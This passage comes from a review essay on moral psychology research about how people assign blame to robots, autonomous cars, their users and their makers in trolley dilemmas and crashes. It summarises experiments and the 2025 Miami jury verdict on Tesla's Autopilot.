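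All of these victims also took an active part in the accident. One was driving the other car and another was jaywalking. People on a railway track, or a pedestrian whom a car hits to save five others, contribute much less to the outcome. To blame them, observers would have to fault them simply for being there, as some of Danielson's respondents did, and these experiments provide little evidence of how often that happens.

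### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of how much people blame a victim or bystander when a human decides and when a machine does. Two students whose work appears in Bauer (2025), in *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 2)*, had a suitable design in their foggy-road experiment, where a car must hit a pedestrian or a wall. Of their 420 German participants, 57% held the car or driver morally responsible when the pedestrian crossed lawfully and 46% when she crossed on red. Her conduct affected how participants judged the decider, but the students didn't ask them to judge the pedestrian herself.

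The closest recent evidence is *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 199 US participants acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a scam with a cloned voice or the deletion of a business's data. Each participant judged two cases, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

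About 36% of participants had given the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then gave the AI's whole share to the company. Another raised the other shares roughly in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

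In 71 of the 97 judgments that had assigned blame to the AI (73%), participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user. The victim's share rose in 40 of these. Many of these participants may have just divided the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to the blame each already had, which involves no change of opinion about anyone. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted how often a party ended up with more than its proportional share. The victim or the user did in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), and the victim did in only 13.

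These results show what can happen in a courtroom, where jurors have to reassign the machine's share of the blame to the other parties. Participants in an ordinary vignette experiment can leave it with the machine, as those who judged the self-driving taxi did. Nguyen and colleagues also did not test a version with a human in the AI's place, so jurors might treat the victim the same way if they had to disregard a person, such as an employee with legal immunity. Some of the 13 judgments against the victim may only reflect imprecise arithmetic, since people rarely reproduce exact proportions when they enter percentages a second time.

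## How is the machine itself judged in a trolley dilemma?

People usually blame a human in a trolley case more for killing one person to save several than for doing nothing. The difference is much smaller when a machine decides, and people may even blame the machine more for doing nothing. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz reported this asymmetry in 2015 and have been testing it with colleagues ever since, but it has held up only in part. Many of their participants also refused to blame a machine for anything, and some people who refuse hold its programmers responsible instead.

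### A runaway train in a coal mine

In their story, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering. The train will hit a wall and kill them unless someone switches it to a side rail, where it will slow down but kill a miner working there. The decider is a repairman in one version and an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in another. Participants learn whether the decider switched the train, then say how much blame the decider deserves. The story leaves less room for the reactions Danielson met in his survey. The victims are all at work, so nobody can call them trespassers, and the single miner, who wears a headset against the noise of a power tool, is unlikely to hear a warning.

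*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) summarizes a 2015 study in which participants blamed the human considerably more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost as much for leaving it alone as for switching it. Far fewer participants thought it morally wrong for the robot to sacrifice the miner than for the human to do so.

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) tested whether this depended on the kind of robot people imagined, in three online experiments with 633, 941 and 423 participants. Most participants saw the decider drawn as a man, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI. In the third experiment, the decider had to drop a heavy cart onto the track to slow the train, and some participants read the text without a picture. All participants rated blame on a slider from "none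 at all" to "the most blame possible". The average ratings in the first and third experiments were as follows.

| | Human acts | Human stands back | Robot acts | Robot stands back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Experiment 3, no picture | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Experiment 3, mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The robot received at most about 7 points of extra blame for standing back. The human accounts for most of the asymmetry, receiving 18 to 31 points more blame for acting than for standing back.

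The second experiment, the largest of the three, did not reproduce the asymmetry. Participants blamed both deciders more for acting than for not acting, by 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot. In the first experiment, the asymmetry appeared only with neutral wording, and not when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner".

The third experiment is also weaker than it looks. Malle and Scheutz report p = .031 for the version without pictures, but their test statistic (F = 3.55) corresponds to a p of about .06 on the usual two-sided test. With pictures, p was .08. So only the first experiment clearly meets the usual 5% standard, although the difference between human and robot was in the same direction in all three.

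Malle and Scheutz concluded that the asymmetry holds only for mechanical-looking robots, because participants judged the humanoid robot and the AI much as they judged the man. I would treat that conclusion as tentative, because a direct comparison of the two robots in the first experiment gave p = .11, a difference that could easily be chance. Appearance may matter in other ways. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) found that participants condemned a decision to save the larger number more strongly when a "creepy" robot made it than when a human or a pleasant-looking robot did.

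The asymmetry seems to hold outside the United States too. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared participants in Japan and the United States and found that both groups judged a robot more harshly than a human for failing to intervene. A 2025 paper by Malle's group covers thirteen studies. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarises its finding as follows: people hold humans and robots to similar norms in these dilemmas but blame humans less for inaction.

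In that summary, the difference appears in cases of inaction, but in the 2016 experiments it appeared mostly in cases of action. Part of the discrepancy may come from how researchers count participants who won't blame a machine.

### People who refuse to blame a machine

Malle and Scheutz asked participants to explain their ratings in writing. Of those who judged a robot or an AI, 35.5% rejected it as a target of blame in the first experiment, 32.5% in the second and 23% in the third. Only 12% to 17% refused to say whether the machine had done something morally wrong. The researchers explain the difference by arguing that wrongness is mainly a judgment of an action, while blame is a judgment of an agent.

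Those who refused often set the slider to zero, which lowers the machine's average without reflecting a lenient judgment. In the third experiment's version without pictures, the robot averaged 26.4. If 23% of participants refused and all of them chose zero, the others averaged 26.4/0.77, or about 34. That is 12 points more than the human received for standing back and 19 fewer than he received for acting. Excluding the refusals therefore widens the gap between robot and human for inaction and narrows it for action.

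For this reason the researchers also analysed their results without the participants who refused. That makes sense for comparing the standards people apply to humans and robots. But these participants are the most interesting ones for anyone who wants to know who, if anyone, is blamed in the machine's place. In the group's earlier studies, 25% to 35% of participants had either denied that the robot had moral capacities or held its programmers responsible, which are quite different answers. Someone who regards a robot as a tool might blame the programmer, the mine's owner or nobody, and a zero on the robot's slider would fit any of these views.

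Refusal is also common in military cases. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) described a choice between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which would put a child's life at risk, and cancelling the strike, which would risk a terrorist attack. The decider was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI. While 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, only 51% were comfortable making them about the drone. A drone may sound more like a weapon than a decision-maker. But a body doesn't always make people more reluctant to judge a machine. In the third mining experiment, 45% of those who saw pictures refused to blame the stationary AI, and only 26% refused to blame a robot.

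Respondents who were willing to judge the machines applied the same norms to all three deciders but blamed them differently. According to *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), these respondents blamed the human pilot more for disobeying an order to launch than for obeying it, but blamed the AI equally for both.

People blame the human more for acting in the mine case, but more for holding back in this one. In both cases, the human has a familiar excuse for one of his options. The repairman can say that he was unwilling to kill, and the pilot can say that he had orders. Malle, Magar and Scheutz suggest that people may not grant robots the same justifications. This doesn't always leave the machine worse off, since people blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying.

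### Do people want machines to save the most lives?

The early mining results suggested that people expect robots to be utilitarian, which in these experiments means saving the most lives. Sundvall and colleagues point out that in a trolley case the utilitarian choice is also the only one that requires action. People may blame a robot that does nothing because they wonder why anyone gave it the job, regardless of whether they think one person should be sacrificed to save four.

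One study of eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, used a case in which doing nothing is not an option. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, everyone falls into the sea, and the damaged boats drift far apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the two motorboaters or the fisherman. In the first three experiments, people judged a robot more favourably for saving the fisherman. In the first, however, they did not judge a human more negatively for rescuing the guilty pair. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same preference for saving the innocent. The preference reversed in a later experiment, where all three victims were equally innocent or equally at fault, and people judged the robot more favourably for saving two.

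Some of Danielson's respondents also seemed to put innocence before numbers. The rescue experiments suggest that this is not limited to one internet survey, and that people apply the principle more strictly to a robot than to a human. The principle also gives people a reason to discuss the victims' conduct even when the question is only about the machine. But the motorboaters were drunk and caused the crash. Participants who held this against them were using a fact in the story, which is very different from finding fault with someone who merely stood on a track.

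In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) found that people judged an autonomous car's action more harshly than a human driver's, whichever action it took. The vehicle could either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians. Participants rated the action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). In the first experiment, with 360 participants, the human driver's action averaged 3.64 and the autonomous car's 3.18. In the second, with 755 participants, the averages were 3.39 and 2.86.

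Saving more lives improved the ratings of the driver and the car by similar amounts. In the second experiment, when the person inside died to save five pedestrians instead of one, the rating rose by 0.39 for the driver and 0.47 for the car. The first experiment had found weak evidence that numbers mattered more for the car and that drivers earned extra credit for sacrificing themselves, but neither result recurred in the larger sample. A third group in that sample read about a car whose driving system was named "Alina". Its actions received an average rating of 3.11, which closed nearly half of the gap between the unnamed car and the human driver.

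These ratings don't measure blame, however. Someone can think a car shouldn't choose who dies without blaming the car for its choice. When researchers have asked about blame, they have often found a smaller difference between humans and machines. Stojilović's participants ended up blaming the taxi driver and the self-driving taxi about equally, and Meier and colleagues found in their first two studies that breaking a norm increased blame by similar amounts for humans and machines.

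### What if the machine seems able to plan or to feel?

The results may vary partly because "a robot" can mean anything from a factory arm to something like a colleague. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, controlled for this by describing the machine's mental abilities. Their 625 British participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The descriptions gave each machine high or low agency (the ability to plan and act) and high or low experience (the ability to feel, such as pain or guilt). Participants then read about nine incidents involving Alice, from plagiarised song lyrics to a swerve that injures a pedestrian, and rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was.

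The researchers estimated how rated wrongness (W) depends on perceived harm (H) and perceived intention (I), all on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns below apply their equations to two extreme cases.

| Alice | Estimated wrongness (W) | Severe accident (H = 1, I = 0) | Severe deliberate harm (H = 1, I = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI | 0.41 | 0.95 |
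| Machine with low agency | 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I | 0.58 | 0.80 |

People judge a low-agency machine more by results than they judge a human. They are harsher on the machine for a severe accident and milder on it for deliberate harm. They judge a high-agency machine nearly the same as a human. Describing the machine as able to feel made no consistent difference.

The gaps are smaller for more typical ratings. At the median ratings of 0.4 for harm and 0.2 for intention, the equations give a wrongness of 0.34 for the human, 0.35 for the high-agency machine and 0.39 for the low-agency one. None of the nine incidents was a standard trolley case, and wrongness is not the same as blame. Still, the pattern fits Stojilović's finding that learning a crash was intentional raised blame about twice as much for a human driver as for a self-driving car.

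### Value forks and the engineers behind the robot

What people think a machine should do is a separate question from how much they blame it. Kneer and Viehoff (2025) call it a "value fork" when people expect an AI and a human to act differently in the same situation. Chen and Xie report that in Kneer and Viehoff's research on scarce resources, people more often thought that an AI should put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit than that a human should. Like the preference for saving the fisherman, this is a preference against utilitarian machines. Kneer and Viehoff do not expect forks in ordinary trolley cases, because most people favour saving the larger number whoever decides. Forks can appear when saving the group means using the victim as an instrument, as in the footbridge case, where Chen and Xie note that more people want a robot to sacrifice the victim than want a human to.

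Their own experiment presented the runaway mine train dilemma to 1,002 US adults and added the robot's makers to the comparison. Some participants judged the repairman or the robot. Others were told that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and judged either the robot or the engineers for programming it. The table gives the percentages who approved of sending the train towards the single miner.

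| Whom participants judged | It is permissible | It should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Judgments of the repairman and the robot did not reliably differ. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot's action by about 10 percentage points on both questions. The engineers also received 13 points less approval than the robot on the question of what should happen.

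Chen and Xie suggest that participants may accept a sacrifice in an emergency but object to making it a rule for every future case, or that they may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. Either way, observers could blame an engineer for writing the rule even though they would have approved of a repairman who made the same sacrifice on the spot. The experiment doesn't show that they would, because participants judged permission and duty before the act, not blame afterwards.

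### Do people blame the machine literally?

A participant who gives a robot 40 points of blame may think the robot deserves it, or may be using "the robot" as shorthand for whoever built it or sent it out. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) studied what people think a robot knows. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot that "can take his own decisions". The versions also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Each of the 513 participants read one of the twelve versions.

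On the whole, participants attributed as much knowledge to the robot as to the human or the firm. To test whether participants meant this literally, the researchers asked how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew, "knew" (in quotation marks), had information or was aware that the groundwater would be polluted. Someone who thinks robots know things only figuratively should prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot, but participants didn't. They also judged the pollution wrong if Jarvis knew about it and not wrong if Jarvis didn't, whether Jarvis was a robot, a human or a firm.

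These answers support the literal reading, and so do participants' explanations in the mining experiments. Those who accepted the robot as a moral agent mostly gave the same reasons as those who judged the human, such as how many people died and whether the decider had a choice. But Stuart and Kneer gave their robot a man's name and called it "he", which may have encouraged participants to imagine a mechanical person. Simply naming a car "Alina" made people view it more favourably.

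Chen and Xie's results are another reason to doubt that people mean a robot's makers when they judge "the robot." Approval fell when the engineers were mentioned, but mentioning them should have made little difference if participants who read only about a robot had already been thinking of the engineers.

Other evidence suggests that people do consider the humans behind the machine. Some of those who refuse to blame a robot hold its programmers responsible. Stojilović's participants gave very similar scores to the self-driving taxi, its makers and the taxi company. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 7.6% of the written explanations about the robot objected to a machine making life-and-death decisions, and this rose to 12.4% when the story mentioned the engineers.

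The pollution story also gave Stuart and Kneer an unexpected result. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the firm. They even blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. This difference was barely significant (p = .047) and was not significant for the robot that did not know (p = .078), so it needs replication.

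Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation is that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, so that the blame doesn't disappear. Alternatively, people may use blame to change someone's behaviour or make an example of them, and may think this works better on a human than on a robot. On either account, blame for the robot falls just when blame for some human should rise. That would be odd if participants were using the robot's score to record their blame of its makers, and would look much more like a transfer of blame from the robot to a human. But the researchers asked only about Jarvis, not about how much blame the farming company deserved for putting a robot in charge of its fields, so we can't tell whether the blame shifted to the company.

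## When does blame fall on the user, and when on the maker?

People tend to blame whoever decided in advance what the machine would do. When the manufacturer decided, people blame the manufacturer more and the user less. They don't blame the user less when the user set the machine's rule. Users also get more blame if they knew what the machine would do, could have overridden it, had been told to supervise it or owned it. Even a passenger without any controls gets somewhat more blame in a driverless taxi than in an ordinary one.

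### Who wrote the rule?

McManus and Rutchick (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, used a case in which either the man in a car or two construction workers had to die. In one version the man was driving an ordinary car. In others he had bought an autonomous car programmed by either the manufacturer or himself. Participants blamed him less than the driver of the ordinary car if the manufacturer had written the program, but not if he had written it himself.

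The car's owner did nothing during the accident in either autonomous version, so the difference in blame must come from what he did beforehand. An owner who programs the car has already made the choice that the car carries out.

These results don't show who is blamed instead when the owner is blamed less, because McManus and Rutchick focused on the owner. They called for research on cases where several parties could be blamed.

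*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) examined that question for robot soldiers as well as cars. Participants blamed human drivers and soldiers more than people who had left the same task to a machine. When the human was less involved in the harm, or did not know about the programming that led to it, participants blamed the human less and blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more.

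Participants showed this pattern both when they rated each party separately and when they divided a fixed total among the parties. The increase for the makers was therefore not just a result of having to split a fixed total.

This looks much more like a transfer of blame than the result for the self-driving taxi in Stojilović and colleagues' experiment, where the taxi company gained blame and the decider lost none. The two results are compatible, because a private owner who stops driving has a driver's blame to lose, while the taxi company was never the driver.

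If the machine learns its own rule, its programmers may also escape some of the blame. In a 2018 survey, 799 students at a Swiss university read about four incidents, including a train derailment that killed five people, and ticked everyone they considered criminally responsible. The researchers varied how far a technical system was involved. When a highly automated system was at fault, 23% of the answers named the programmer and 48% the software company. When the system had also developed further by learning from data, the figures were 14% and 44%.

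Blame on users rose only slightly as blame on programmers fell. At most 7% of people blamed the machine at any level of automation. The share who held nobody responsible rose from 10% to 12%.

McManus and Rutchick suggest that governments could influence whom people blame by choosing whether to regulate how cars are programmed. A rule that applied to every car would leave owners no choice. If buyers could instead select a setting that protects passengers over pedestrians, their results suggest that observers would blame those who chose it. A manufacturer might welcome such a setting for that reason, although it would still have decided which options to offer.

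### What did the user know?

*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* found that people blame users less when the users don't know about a machine's programming. This fits the philosophical view that responsibility requires knowledge as well as control. But people seem to assign some responsibility to a user even when the user knows little.

In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, participants held users of driverless cars more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers, even though the users could not steer. The difference remained when the owner or customer was not in the car, and when participants imagined themselves in the user's place.

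Participants expected the users of driverless cars, more than the taxi passenger, to foresee the possible consequences of using the car. The researchers found no support for the more obvious explanation that participants wrongly thought the users could influence the car.

It isn't clear what the users should have foreseen. People who hail ordinary taxis also know that taxis sometimes hit pedestrians. Participants may have thought of a driverless car as an unusual risk that the user had chosen to take. If so, the extra responsibility should shrink as driverless taxis become familiar. Researchers could test this by comparing cities where driverless taxis are common with cities where they are not. Participants may also have held the user responsible first and then decided that the user should have foreseen the accident.

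McManus and Rutchick found that automation reduces the owner's blame, but they compared the owner with someone driving a car, not someone riding in a taxi. The owner of a driverless car may get less blame for a crash than a driver would, but more than a taxi passenger would.

### Does it matter if the user could have taken over?

McManus and Rutchick also tested an autonomous car with an override switch. When the owner had the switch but didn't use it, participants blamed him about as much as the driver of an ordinary car. They blamed him more if he used it. So automation seems to have reduced the owner's blame only when he couldn't override the car.

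Blaming the owner would be reasonable if he had plenty of time to see what the car was about to do and stop it, because letting it happen would then be partly his decision. In a real emergency, though, a person who has been reading or looking out of the window may have a second or less to react.

*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found that a manual mode increases blame on the human even when the human lacks the time or ability to use it. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes the experiments. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a person who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it accidentally swerves into traffic and hits another car, severely injuring both drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself. The others read that it also had a manual mode,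 but the owner had chosen the autonomous one.

Participants used seven-point scales to rate the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and how angry they were with the owner. Overall, they condemned the owner more if the car had a manual mode. They rated the manufacturer as more liable than the owner in both versions, but less so when there was a manual mode. The option to drive therefore shifted some of the blame from the maker to the user.

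The sample was small, but the result recurred among people whose own cars had some capacity for autonomous driving, and in three very different cases:

- a robot surgeon mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour and kills the patient
- an AI radiologist overlooks an early cancer
- a stock-picking robot puts all of a widow's money into a company that goes bankrupt hours later

In each case, participants considered the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human operator, and a manual override narrowed the difference.

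Arnestad and colleagues attribute the increase to the mere existence of a manual mode. But in the Norwegian car story, as Dinerstein describes it, only the owner with a manual mode had explicitly chosen the autonomous mode over driving. Participants may have blamed the owner for that choice rather than for failing to grab the wheel in time. A version in which the manual mode is locked for the journey would separate the effect of having the mode from the effect of choosing not to use it, since the owner couldn't have chosen to drive.

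Blaming the owner for choosing the autonomous mode would still be odd, because the car in the story drove more safely than a human. Someone who wanted to protect other people on the road should have let it drive. In a later experiment with 454 Americans, a fully autonomous car injured a child, and the researchers varied whether the AI was as likely as a human to make mistakes or less likely. When the car had a manual mode, participants believed more strongly that the human had caused the accident and could have acted differently. Both beliefs went with more blame. Arnestad and colleagues think participants imagined that the human might have done better at that moment, even if the machine was generally the better driver.

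People still want a manual mode, even though observers blame them more when they have one. Another 97 Americans chose between two autonomous cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Most preferred the one with the manual mode, although they had read that the autonomous mode was safer and faster and caused less wear.

### Can a company avoid blame by requiring supervision?

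A company can go further than offering a manual mode and tell users that they must watch the road and be ready to intervene. Two experiments, with 310 and 260 American participants, tested whether this protects the company from blame. Both experiments were based on a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was distracted.

In the story, a test driver called Kate is looking at her phone when her company's car hits and kills a pedestrian who is crossing illegally. The self-driving mode was either off or on. If it was on, the company had either said the car needed constant supervision, said it didn't, or said nothing about it. Participants rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 100. The average ratings for Kate and the company were as follows.

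| | Self-driving off | On, supervision required | On, supervision not mentioned | On, supervision not required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate, first experiment | 74 | 74 | 63 | 61 |
| Company, first experiment | 40 | 52 | 60 | 64 |
| Kate, second experiment | 65 | 60 | 64 | 50 |
| Company, second experiment | 34 | 59 | 58 | 57 |

Participants held Kate more responsible when she was told to supervise the car than when she was told she didn't need to, by 13 points in the first experiment and 11 in the second. Requiring supervision didn't consistently reduce the company's responsibility, which was 13 points lower in the first experiment but slightly higher in the second, where the difference could easily be chance.

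A difference in wording may explain why the first result didn't recur. The version of the first story in which supervision was unnecessary also described the technology as being in its final phase of development. A company that tells its driver not to watch an unfinished car sounds reckless. The second story left out the stage of development, and people judged the company no more harshly when it told Kate that she could relax.

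In both experiments, participants rated the company 12 to 25 points more responsible when the car was driving itself, whatever the company had told Kate. The same company made the car in every version, which provides the comparison for makers that Stojilović and colleagues' experiment lacked. But the company also employed Kate and operated the car, so some of the increase may have been for sending her out in it rather than for building it.

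Participants' ratings of the pedestrian's responsibility did not change reliably between versions in either experiment. This doesn't support the idea that people blame the victim more when a machine is driving, although the samples were too small to rule out an increase as slight as the one Stojilović and colleagues found. The company's size had no consistent effect either. In the first experiment, responsibility ratings were higher overall when the company was small, and in the second its size had no reliable effect. The researchers had expected people to blame a large company more.

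In the first experiment, 33% of participants also thought the company's chief executive should be criminally responsible when supervision was required, and 49% thought so when it was not. Even with the self-driving mode off, 27% thought so, though nothing in the story connected the chief executive with Kate's phone. Some participants evidently had a very broad idea of criminal responsibility or were not answering very carefully, so the increase from 27% is more informative than the percentages themselves.

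Kate kept considerable responsibility even when the company had told her she didn't need to watch the road. In the Swiss survey, automation relieved users of much more of the blame. Averaged over the four incidents, 81% of answers named the user as criminally responsible when the system was only assisting, compared with 27% when it was highly automated. In the train story, the driver with the assisting system should have been monitoring an autopilot and failed to step in. The driver with the highly automated system could not have stepped in, and the autopilot had been programmed incorrectly.

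The driver can no longer prevent the derailment, and the story now includes a programming mistake for which someone else is responsible. Either change could account for much of the fall from 81% to 27%. Kate's situation differed on both counts, because she was looking at her phone in every version and nothing in the story indicated that she couldn't have braked. Being allowed to look away seems to excuse a user less than being unable to prevent the harm.

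The Swiss students also held more parties responsible when a machine was involved. They named an average of 1.12 parties when a human acted alone and 1.63 when a system assisted. With an assisting system, they still held the user responsible but added others. Responsibility moved away from the user, mainly towards companies, only when the system was more highly automated. The students named the organisation in 22% of answers when its employee acted without a machine, and in 41% when it had deployed a highly automated system that could learn.

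### Do people blame owners for what their machines do?

Owners may be blamed for what a machine does simply because it is theirs, as dog owners are when their dogs bite. Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, compared robots with pets, children and employees in two experiments. In the first, with 165 participants, a man called Kenny is at a park with Ari, who is his robot, pet, child or employee, depending on the version. Ari wanders off and finds a boy whose teddy bear has fallen into a pond, then either returns the bear or runs away with it.

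Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether Kenny or Ari deserved more of the blame or praise. When Ari was a robot, their ratings were about 1.5 points closer to Kenny for blame than for praise. When Ari was an employee, the ratings showed no such difference, and Ari got most of both the blame and the praise.

The second experiment, with 179 participants, was set in a gated backyard because Kenny might have seemed negligent for letting a robot wander around a park. Ari attacks a man who enters the yard, and the man turns out to be either a criminal or an elderly neighbour with dementia. Participants now rated the two characters separately. When the victim was the neighbour, they blamed the robot's owner 0.98 points more than the robot, but they blamed an employer 1.64 points less than the employee, a security guard.

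Replacing a human guard with a robot shifted the balance of blame by about 2.6 points towards the person in charge. Part of that shift, perhaps most of it, could come from people blaming a robot less than a guard for the same attack, so the person in charge did not necessarily receive 2.6 points more blame.

Washington and Friedman also let participants assign blame only to the robot and its owner, not to a manufacturer. Participants who thought a robot shouldn't attack confused old men might have put much of the blame on the company that built it if they could have rated it too.

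When the intruder was a criminal, participants praised the robot's owner 0.69 points less than the robot, so an owner risks blame for a robot's harmful acts without the same chance of praise for its helpful ones. It is unclear how this would work in a trolley case, where one choice both kills and saves. The owner gets the blame if observers focus on the person who died, but the machine may get most of the praise if they focus on the five survivors.

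A user can receive extra responsibility without owning the machine, as passengers in the driverless taxi did in the study *Not in Control, but Liable?* Owning a machine usually involves other things that also attract blame, such as choosing the model, being able to change its settings and profiting from its work. An experiment on ownership alone would have to keep these the same, for instance by comparing someone who owns a driverless car with someone who has a long lease on an identical one.

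### How a Miami jury divided the responsibility

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility for a death between the driver of a partly automated car and its maker. The driver was supposed to be in charge, and the car never had to choose whom to hit, so the case was not a dilemma. In an experiment on such cars, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer. Young (2022) reports in *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* that they put most of the blame on the driver, even though the researchers argue that drivers can't reasonably avoid such crashes.

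In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. The car went through an intersection and hit a couple standing beside their parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla maintained that McGee was at fault, while the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have alerted him and braked, according to the BBC's *Tesla found partly to blame for fatal Autopilot crash*.

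The jurors accepted part of each argument, holding McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Reuters, 2025). According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, the jurors found that the technology had enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and had then failed to warn him that the road was ending.

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, also criticised a decision that Tesla had made long before the crash. He told reporters after the verdict that the company had designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways but had chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere, DW reported. Although McGee chose to use Autopilot on that road, criticising Tesla for allowing it is similar to blaming a manufacturer for a car's rule in a trolley case.

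The jury's split is fairly close to what the experiments would suggest. Kate, like McGee, was looking at her phone in a car she was supposed to supervise. Her share of the combined responsibility assigned to her and the company was 59% in the first experiment and 50% in the second, compared with McGee's 67%. The comparison is rough because Kate was a test driver working for the company and hit a pedestrian who was crossing illegally, whereas McGee was a customer and his victims were standing off the road.

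The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for the crash, but the damages make Tesla's share look far larger than McGee's. The jurors set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed 33%, or about $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant and would not pay his share. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they reflect a harsh judgment of Tesla's conduct, but they are not a share of responsibility for the crash.

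Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the result a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory and a warning that blaming the driver may not work with juries. Blaming the driver partly worked here, since the jurors assigned two thirds of the responsibility to McGee, which reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. But they did not treat his carelessness as a complete excuse for the company, and neither did the participants who read about Kate.

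The trial judge refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla has since settled several other lawsuits over its driver-assistance systems, including one over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a fire engine in California. When a case settles before trial, no jury decides what percentage of the responsibility belongs to the driver and what percentage to the maker.

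In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the Miami verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which cites the electric-vehicle site Electrek. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million, but McGee would still be 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

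## Who is blamed when a human and a machine share control?

When a human and a machine can both act to prevent a death and only one of them makes a mistake, people blame the one that made it. When both make a mistake, people usually blame the human more than the machine. This is mostly because they blame a machine less when it has a human partner, not because they blame a human more when the partner is a machine. In a trolley dilemma, having a human partner no longer reduces the blame on the machine.

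### Two drivers in one car

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans about cars with two drivers. The primary driver drives, while the secondary driver watches and can override the primary driver's decisions. Either can be a human or a machine. A Tesla on Autopilot roughly fits this description, with a machine as the primary driver and a human as the secondary one. Toyota's Guardian system reverses the roles. In 2020 the team published a revised paper, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, with two more experiments.

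In one story, Hank is driving on a mountain road when he sees a man walking in his lane. The brakes fail. Hank could move into the other, empty lane but stays in his own. The car's software could override him but doesn't, and the car kills the man. The researchers call this a missed intervention, and both Hank and the software are at fault. In a bad intervention, the man is walking in the other lane. Hank correctly stays in his own, but the software overrides him and steers into the man. Other participants read versions in which the software was driving and Hank could override it.

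Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings hardly differed, so the researchers combined them. In some of the experiments, half of the participants rated the company that made the car instead of the car, and the researchers combined those ratings too.

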